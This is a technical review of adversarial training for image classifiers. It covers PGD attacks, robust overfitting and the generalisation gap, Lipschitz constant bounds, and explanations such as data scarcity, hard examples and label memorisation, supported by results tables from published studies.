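# Lipschitz regularisation as a remedy for poor generalisation of adversarial training

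## Adversarial training and the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to resist small changes to an image that are designed to make it give the wrong answer. During training, the method replaces each image with the worst altered version it can find within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and adjusts the network to classify that version correctly. The trained network resists such changes much better on the training images than on new ones. One proposed remedy is to keep the network's Lipschitz constant small during training. This constant measures how strongly a function can amplify a change in its input, so keeping it small might help the resistance carry over to new images.

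### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term adversarial example for an image that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. They constructed one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Training on noisy images is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the harmful changes.

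Such a search needs a limit on the size of the change, or perturbation. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. This limits the perturbation's maximum norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm. The main alternative limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, its $\ell_2$ norm.

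Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reads

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low under attack.

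Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as an average over the population of images. Training can only minimise the sum over the training images, which is the objective Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) give in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Weights that make this sum small can still leave the population average large.

### The PGD attack, step by step

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set the limit at 8 and the step size at 2, and took seven steps. For one image the procedure runs as follows:

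1. Draw a random perturbation within the limit and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign at each value tells whether a small increase there would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back to the limit any value that has moved more than 8 from the original. This is the projection.
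5. Repeat the last three operations until seven steps are complete.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

A pixel with a value of 100 and a random start of +5 begins at 105. If the gradient there is positive, the first step raises it to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the second step raises it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Once every image in the batch has been perturbed, the training algorithm updates the weights as usual, using the loss on the perturbed images.

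PGD might stop far below the true maximum, and an update computed at one particular perturbation might not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for the first problem by restarting PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much better perturbation, though Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated ones might exist. On the second problem, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximises it exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in practice the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

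### Robust accuracy, the gap and robust overfitting

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, and robust error is one minus this share. Both depend on the attack, so they have to be reported with the attack used, and two defences are comparable only under the same attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation, each robust accuracy figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the true worst case.

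The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on held-out data. Robust overfitting is a change over time, in which robust test accuracy falls later in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Rice and colleagues coined the term after repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment, where robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut and rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

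The gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy can grow without robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls as training continues. Suppose that robust training accuracy climbs from 50% to 80% while robust test accuracy climbs from 45% to 50%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, but robust overfitting occurs only if test accuracy then falls, for example back to 45%. Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that performs best on validation data instead of the last one, can recover those 5 points, but it doesn't reduce the gap that already exists at that checkpoint.

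A smaller generalisation gap is not always an improvement. A network that gives every image the same label has no gap on a balanced ten-class problem, but its robust accuracy is 10%. Any remedy that makes the training set harder to fit will tend to narrow the gap, so robust accuracy on held-out data is a better measure of whether the remedy works.

### Global and local Lipschitz constants

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use one definition for both kinds of Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$ on a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$, it is the largest ratio of output change to input change (strictly, the least upper bound of these ratios):

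$$L(f,\mathcal{X}) = \sup_{x \ne y \,\in\, \mathcal{X}} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The Lipschitz constant is global if $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible input, and local at $x$ if $\mathcal{X}$ contains only the inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. For a function of one variable, the constant is the steepest slope. The function $x^2$ has a constant of 2 between −1 and 1, a constant of about 20 close to $x = 10$, and no finite global constant, because its slope grows without bound. A local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller.

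A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The bias $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. In Euclidean distance, this is the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 10. Convolutions are also linear maps, so they have spectral norms too, although computing them takes more care.

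Between the linear layers sit activation functions, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two numbers never end up further apart after a ReLU than they were before it, so its constant is 1. For a network with two linear layers and a ReLU $\rho$ between them, $f(x) = W_2\,\rho(W_1x)$, these facts combine:

$$\begin{aligned}\|f(x)-f(y)\| &\le \|W_2\|_2\,\|\rho(W_1x)-\rho(W_1y)\| \\ &\le \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1x-W_1y\| \\ &\le \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\,\|x-y\|.\end{aligned}$$

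The first and third lines use the spectral norms, and the second uses the ReLU's Lipschitz constant of 1. Each further layer multiplies the bound by its own spectral norm, so the product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound in 2013 and computed the factors for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight such layers. The factors lay between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

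The bound needs adjusting for newer designs. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the constant of GELU, a smoother activation, as about 1.13, and each GELU layer multiplies the bound by that factor. A residual block adds its own input back to its output, so its constant is at most one plus that of the part it wraps. Standard self-attention, the core of transformer networks, has no finite global constant.

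### Why the product overstates the constant

Take two layers with the matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-layer network with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$ and a ReLU between them computes $(10\max(0,x_1),\ 10\max(0,x_2))$, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. This bound is ten times too large because the first layer stretches only the first coordinate and the second layer only the second, so no direction is stretched by a factor of 10 twice.

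Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants generally overestimates the network's true constant. The two are equal only when the direction that one layer stretches most becomes, after the activation, the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case, where every layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, they found that the product bound for a network of five linear layers is roughly a hundred times too large. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for two layers.

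The ReLU causes a second kind of slack in the bound. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, considered the absolute value function, which a network can write as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Its slope is never steeper than 1. The first layer is the column $(1,-1)$ and the second the row $(1,1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it treats the two hidden units as if they could be active together, which they never are. Huster and colleagues proved that, with layer norms measured in the maximum norm, no ReLU network can represent this function with a product below 2. A cap on the product therefore excludes some functions whose actual Lipschitz constant is within the cap.

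The size of the slack depends on how the network is trained. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) compared a layer-by-layer bound of this kind with the steepest gradient they could find in a small convolutional network. The bound was about 40 times that gradient after ordinary training and 1.4 times after training that penalised the bound. The true Lipschitz constant may be larger than the steepest gradient found, so both ratios may overstate the slack.

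### The margin guarantee

A classifier produces one score per class and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input, so a perturbation of a given size can't change the predicted class if the margin is large enough.

Let $F$ be the vector of scores, $L$ its Lipschitz constant, and $d = F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ the change in scores that a perturbation causes. By definition $\|d\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of the correct class $c$ over a rival $j$ changes by $d_c - d_j$. For any two numbers, $(|a|+|b|)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, and therefore

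$$|d_c-d_j| \;\le\; |d_c|+|d_j| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{d_c^2+d_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If the margin is larger than $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$, the prediction cannot change. The factor is $\sqrt2$ because, for a fixed total change in the scores, the margin shrinks most when the correct score falls and one other score rises by the same amount. In the maximum norm, with $L$ measured in that norm too, both scores can move by the full amount at once, so the factor becomes 2, as Luo and colleagues show.

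For the two-layer network above and a margin of 3, the true Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.21 changes the prediction. The product bound of 100 guarantees this only for perturbations shorter than 0.021. Both guarantees are valid, but the looser bound understates the network's robustness. For the same reason, Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist.

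Spectral norms bound the effect of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, but the usual adversarial limit applies to each pixel value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. Guaranteeing robustness at that limit with spectral norms would require a margin of about 2.5 times $L$.

The constant also means little without the margin. Halving the weights of a bias-free last layer halves both $L$ and every margin but changes no prediction. Even a small constant with ample margins on the training images does not guarantee robust accuracy on new ones. Huster and colleagues constructed a function that classifies every training point correctly, keeps the same prediction in a wide region around each point, and has a Lipschitz constant as low as the distance between the classes allows. They expected it to generalise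 poorly. Showing that a small constant improves robust accuracy on new data therefore requires a further argument or an experiment.

Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound in the hope of better generalisation. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) added spectral normalisation to adversarial training. This technique rescales a layer's weights so that its spectral norm stays at or below a set value. Adversarial training lowers the loss within a small region around each training image, whereas a Lipschitz limit constrains the function everywhere, including around images outside the training set. Combining the two is meant to make robustness carry over to those images.

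## How large the gap between training and test robustness is

An adversarially trained network can withstand attack on almost every training image but only about half of new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, which has more channels per layer than a standard residual network. Under a PGD attack, the network's accuracy was nearly perfect on training images and 47% on test images, a gap of about 50 points.

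Most of this gap appears only under attack. The same network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its gap on unaltered images was at most 13 points. Ordinary training leaves a smaller gap on these images. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer residual network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It classified 94.9% of the test images correctly, so its gap was at most about 5 points.

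The size of the gap also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy with a small gap. They proved that, for a simplified model of the data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, and suggested that CIFAR-10 may contain too few images.

### How robust error changes during training

Rice and colleagues tracked robust error throughout training. Their standard run on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, each a full pass through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The attack used ten PGD steps of size 2/255, with the total perturbation limited to 8/255.

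Training looks normal until the first cut in the learning rate. Robust test error then drops abruptly to 43.2% before rising to 51.4% by the end of training. Between the most robust checkpoint and the end, error on unaltered test images falls slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary accuracy alone would not reveal the loss of robustness.

The same pattern appeared on three other datasets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten; SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives robust test error in per cent. "Best" is the lowest error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

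| Dataset | Per-pixel limit: best | Per-pixel limit: final | Euclidean limit: best | Euclidean limit: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test error slightly understates that error, although choosing it on separate validation images gave nearly the same result. For the per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, the final error varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs, far less than the 8.2-point rise. The 0.4-point figure does not measure how much results would differ between repeated runs.

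On the three smaller datasets, the rise is smaller under the Euclidean limit, but that limit also allows smaller perturbations. It was 128/255, or about 0.5, whereas a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. The smaller rise could equally be due to the weaker attack or the change of norm.

The ImageNet figures come from a different procedure, in which Rice and colleagues continued training two adversarially trained networks that other researchers had released. For the network trained with a per-pixel limit of 4/255, robust error began at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and then rose to an average of 85.5%. It was still fluctuating by about 9 points at the end, and Rice and colleagues could find no log of the network's earlier training. Error on unaltered images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the damage was not confined to robustness. The result shows that robust overfitting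 can occur on a large dataset, but it doesn't show that ImageNet is almost three times as prone to it as CIFAR-10, even though the raw figures might suggest this.

Since early stopping already avoids the rise, a remedy can add something only by lowering the minimum itself, which is still 43.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Learning rate, width and training method

The rise on CIFAR-10 begins just after the learning rate drops, so the abruptness of the drop seemed like it might be the cause. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules: many small cuts spread over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cycle in which the rate climbs and then falls. None reached as low an error as the abrupt cut. With most of them, the best checkpoint came well before the end of training. With the cyclic schedule it came near the end, but extending that schedule to 300 epochs made both the best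 and the final error worse.

On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate ten times lower, robust test error began to rise before the learning rate was first cut. With perturbations limited in Euclidean norm, it rose from the ninth epoch. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate, although a low rate may still contribute to it.

Learning curves show when robust test accuracy starts to fall, but they cannot identify the cause, because the training loss falls, the weights change and the layers' spectral norms may grow at the same time. If the norms grow during the same epochs in which robust test accuracy falls, the growth might be causing the fall, or both might result from the network fitting the training images more closely. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change the norms while keeping the rest of the training procedure the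 same.

Rice and colleagues also varied the width of a 28-layer Wide ResNet, using a factor that multiplies the number of channels in its layers. Doubling the factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The rise from best to final error shrank from 8.2 to 7.0 points.

Extra width improved robustness on test images while extra epochs eventually reduced it, even though both allow a closer fit to the training set. One possible explanation is that a wider network can represent more functions, some of which may fit the training images and also hold up better on new ones. Extra epochs add no new functions and only lower the same network's training loss, even after its test loss has stopped falling. Consistent with this, the best checkpoint at every width had a higher robust training error than the final network, and both improved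 with additional width.

As network width increases, robust test error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Beyond a width factor of 5, the final error kept falling up to the largest network that Rice and colleagues could train. Making the network smaller is therefore a poor remedy for robust overfitting. A Lipschitz limit restricts a network differently, by excluding steep functions without removing channels, so the width experiments do not show whether it would help.

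The problem also occurs with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on unaltered images plus a penalty on the difference between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed version. In a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, robust test error rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training. The published TRADES result, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also used an early checkpoint for plain adversarial training, its robust test error was 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

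When TRADES was run with two learning-rate schedules on two networks, robust error rose in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network on TRADES's own 100-epoch schedule, which ended before training had converged. A flat robust-error curve in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents robust overfitting.

Single-step adversarial training saves time by replacing the repeated PGD steps with one large step, but it can fail in two ways. The first is *robust overfitting*, which raised the method's error from 53.7% to 59.8% in experiments by Rice and colleagues. The second is *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden collapse in which the network resists the single-step attack but not a stronger one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within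 100 batches, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this collapse, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on held-out data. An experiment that adds a Lipschitz limit to single-step training has to distinguish the two failures, because preventing the collapse would raise robust test accuracy without necessarily improving generalisation.

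### Newer measurements

Later work has reproduced the fall in robust accuracy and measured how it varies with the perturbation limit. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Robust overfitting was slight at 2/255 and grew more severe as the limit increased to 8/255. This is consistent with ordinary training, which amounts to a limit of zero and generally shows no significant overfitting.

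Above a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy falls by fewer percentage points between the best checkpoint and the last. It went from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. Wei and colleagues interpret the smaller falls as an easing of robust overfitting, but any easing is slight. The networks trained with larger limits also had less robust accuracy to lose, and the three falls are 11%, 12% and 10% of the best accuracy.

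At least one training method appears to avoid the fall in robustness between the best and last checkpoints. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares these checkpoints for plain adversarial training, TRADES, the related method MART, and BETA-AT. In BETA-AT, the attack and the training pursue separate objectives instead of raising and lowering the same loss. Its last checkpoint was about as robust as its best one, and clearly more robust than the last checkpoints of the other methods. With early stopping, all four methods performed comparably.

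PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the broadest recent comparison of the generalisation gap, measured under a 20-step PGD attack for 229 networks on seven datasets. The next table shows its CIFAR-10 results for three convolutional networks, with the gap in percentage points followed by robust test accuracy in per cent. VGG-19 is an older design without residual blocks. MART uses a penalty like the one in TRADES but weights it more heavily on images that the network tends to misclassify. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the squared difference between the outputs for the unaltered and the perturbed image.

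| Training method | ResNet-18: gap / test | Wide ResNet: gap / test | VGG-19: gap / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 25.0 / 49.5 | 33.3 / 49.2 | 16.8 / 47.2 |
| TRADES | 16.1 / 53.2 | 26.2 / 54.1 | 20.5 / 47.4 |
| MART | 17.4 / 53.8 | 23.5 / 54.4 | 18.0 / 48.9 |
| ALP | 8.4 / 54.1 | 12.2 / 53.1 | 3.2 / 46.6 |

These gaps are smaller than the 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues measured, but the training settings differed. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, half as many as Rice and colleagues, and used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that was seven times as strong. Either choice could lower robust training accuracy and so narrow the gap.

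TRADES, MART and ALP all penalise the change in a network's output between an image and its perturbed version. A small local Lipschitz constant limits the same change, so their results are indirect evidence about the Lipschitz remedy. On the two residual networks, all three methods had smaller gaps and higher robust test accuracy than plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training has the largest gap among these methods because it lacks such a penalty. Their VGG-19 results do not fit this conclusion. On CIFAR-10, TRADES and MART had larger gaps than plain training, and on CIFAR-100 the gaps were 31.3 points for TRADES and 36.3 for MART, against 15.7 for plain training.

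The gap can also shrink without improving test robustness. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ALP reduced the gap from 37.4 points to 4.0, but robust test accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 26.9% for plain adversarial training. ALP narrowed the gap by fitting the training set less well, and accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 58.1% to 43.7%.

Differences in the gap between networks can be just as misleading, because networks with very different gaps can have almost the same robust test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained two pre-trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, one with 5 million weights and one with 307 million. The small network reached about 54% robust accuracy on the training set and 46.6% on the test set, a gap of 7.3 points. The large network reached about 97% on the training set and 45.2% on the test set, a gap of 51.6 points.

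## Why adversarial training overfits

The robust generalisation gap and robust overfitting may have different causes. The size of the training set doesn't change during training, so a shortage of images could explain why robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks below 60%, but not why it then falls. Most other explanations involve something the network learns only late in training. The case for limiting the Lipschitz constant depends on whether its growth causes the fall or is a by-product of whatever does.

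### Too few images

Schmidt and colleagues derived their result on sample size from a model with two classes in $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a Gaussian distribution around the point $y\theta^*$:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt d, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

The coordinates of $\theta^*$ have a typical size of 1, and $c$ is a constant. One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier that errs on at most 1% of unaltered inputs. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough. No learning algorithm can manage with far fewer. At the highest noise level in the model, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about as bad as guessing, whenever

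$$n \le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while ordinary accuracy still takes one example. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and 55 times the 50,000 training images is about 2.8 million. This figure only indicates the scale, because the theorem's constants are unspecified and photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

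Robustness takes more examples because the weights learned from a single one are mostly noise. With $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, which is about 7.4 in 3,072 dimensions, one example estimates each coordinate of $\theta^*$ with an error of about 7.4, although the coordinate is only about 1. On a new random input, these errors largely cancel, but an attacker can choose the direction to push each coordinate based on its faulty weight, so that the errors add up. Averaging $n$ examples divides the error by $\sqrt n$, so reducing it to 1 takes about 55 examples.

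In this model, the bound applies to any learning algorithm, including one with a Lipschitz limit. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a suitable restriction on the classifier does replace data. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, since rounding removes any change smaller than 1. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. Rounding is flat around the data but jumps at zero, so it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Robustness in the second model therefore requires a function that is flat near the data, but the function can be arbitrarily steep elsewhere.

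Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Because they varied the amount of data directly, this is good evidence that a shortage of data contributes to the gap. The shortage does not explain robust overfitting, which does not occur on some smaller training sets.

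### Hard and ambiguous images

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) scored each training image by the share of epochs in which the network correctly classified its perturbed version. The ranking was similar across random starting weights, training methods and architectures. Low-scoring images often look ambiguous, but only some of them have wrong labels.

They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, with equal numbers from each class, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. The high-scoring half gave high robust accuracy and almost no robust overfitting, in sharp contrast to the low-scoring half. In a finer test, they removed images gradually, lowest-scoring first. Robust overfitting disappeared after they had removed about 30% of the images for plain adversarial training and about 50% for TRADES. It usually remained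 when they removed the same number at random, so the size of the training set can't explain the difference.

Removing these images had little effect on the best checkpoint. Dong, Liu and Shang measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone. They could discard up to 40% of the CIFAR-10 images and lose less than one point of robust accuracy, and discarding only the very lowest-scoring images raised it slightly. The low-scoring images evidently contribute little to robustness even before they start to harm it.

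Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with a different measure in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by average loss under attack over all epochs, then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images at a time. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, while training on a random 10,000 did. On the hardest 10,000, overfitting was even more severe and training failed to produce a robust network. On the full training set, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard images while robust test error rose.

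Hard images still have some value. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added harder ones, robust accuracy improved, provided they stopped training early. Giving hard images less weight in a faster form of adversarial training also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 44.5% to 46.2%.

Both groups changed the training images, so their results are stronger evidence of a cause than a learning curve is. But both ranked images by how much networks struggled to fit them in adversarial training, which doesn't explain what makes an image hard. On this account, a Lipschitz limit would help if it stopped the network from fitting the hard images without affecting its fit to the others. A limit that applies equally everywhere could do this only if hard images require a steeper function than easy ones.

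### One-hot labels and memorisation

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorising their labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) had already tested how much a network can memorise under attack in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, and a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, apparently because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when it began with the ordinary loss and shifted gradually to the loss under attack.

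Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a perturbation can move them closer. An uncertain prediction would be more accurate for these images, but training on one-hot labels pushes the network towards full confidence. The network memorises these labels late in training.

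Two observations are consistent with the explanation that robust overfitting occurs because one-hot labels suit perturbed images poorly. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, which is when one-hot labels suit the perturbed images best. The same images also tended to be hard for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses, where 1 means identical rankings. Both observations would also fit any other account in which certain images become hard under attack.

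Changing the labels is a better test. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. With plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 41.8% at the last. With temporal ensembling, it fell only from 50.6% to 49.6%. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, reached 49.0% but then fell to 44.4%. The benefit seems to depend on which images' labels are softened, since uniform softening should have removed more of the fall if one-hot labels were the whole problem.

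A Lipschitz limit could have a similar effect indirectly. It restricts how fast the scores can change between neighbouring images, and therefore how confident the network can be close to a boundary. Temporal ensembling restricts confidence more selectively, since its targets differ from image to image.

In the same study, Dong, Xu and colleagues compared the robust generalisation gap of many networks with the product of their layers' spectral norms, divided by a margin so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the value. Networks trained on random labels could have a lower value than networks trained on true labels, even though a network that has memorised random labels cannot generalise. A low value therefore does not ensure a small gap. This does not show that lowering the product is useless on correctly labelled images, because the networks differed in their labels as well as their norms.

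### Growth of the Lipschitz constant

Fitting adversarial examples closely can force the Lipschitz constant up. Liu and colleagues proved this for a model with two classes, extending a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke to adversarial training. The labels are +1 and −1, the model's output lies between these values, and the model has $b$ weights. It trains on $n$ examples with $m$ input values each. Three quantities determine how the bound behaves:

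- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label for a given input. It measures how unpredictable the labels are, and represents the difficulty of the examples.
- $C$ is the mean squared error on the perturbed training examples.
- $h$ is the distance by which an attack can move the output, up or down, on every training example. It cannot shrink when the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ grows.

Let $\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$. If $\gamma$ is positive and the model has far more weights than training examples or input values, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least approximately

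$$\frac{\gamma}{2^7}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}.$$

The constant $c$ describes how the data are spread out, $W$ is the range of the weights, and $J$ is the sensitivity of the output to the weights.

The quantity $\gamma$ measures how much label noise the model has fitted. No function of the input can predict the labels with an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, so a lower training error means that the model has fitted noise. An attack can move the output at least $h$ further from the label, so an error of $C$ under attack implies an error of at most $C - h^2$ on the unaltered examples. That error is at least $\gamma$ below $\sigma^2$.

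The Lipschitz constant enters through an assumption about the data called isoperimetry, under which any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Such a function cannot fit random labels across thousands of examples unless the model can represent an enormous number of functions. This is why adding weights lowers the bound.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ and $h = 0.1$. At a training error of 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.01. When the error falls to 0.05, $\gamma$ rises to 0.16, and the bound is about 16 times as high. More difficult examples also raise the bound, through $\sigma^2$, and larger perturbations can raise it, through $h$.

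The bound is tiny, however. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, $\sqrt{nm/b}$ is about 1.7, and dividing by $2^7$ leaves 0.013. Since $\gamma$ is at most 2, the theorem indicates the direction of change but gives very little information about the size of the constant in a real network.

To check the theorem's predictions, Liu and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of their ResNet-18s, using a method by Scaman and Virmaux. The table gives these bounds in units of 10,000.

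| Training images | Per-pixel limit 2/255 | Per-pixel limit 4/255 | Per-pixel limit 8/255 | Euclidean limit 0.5 | Euclidean limit 0.75 | Euclidean limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Random 10,000 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 | 60.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |

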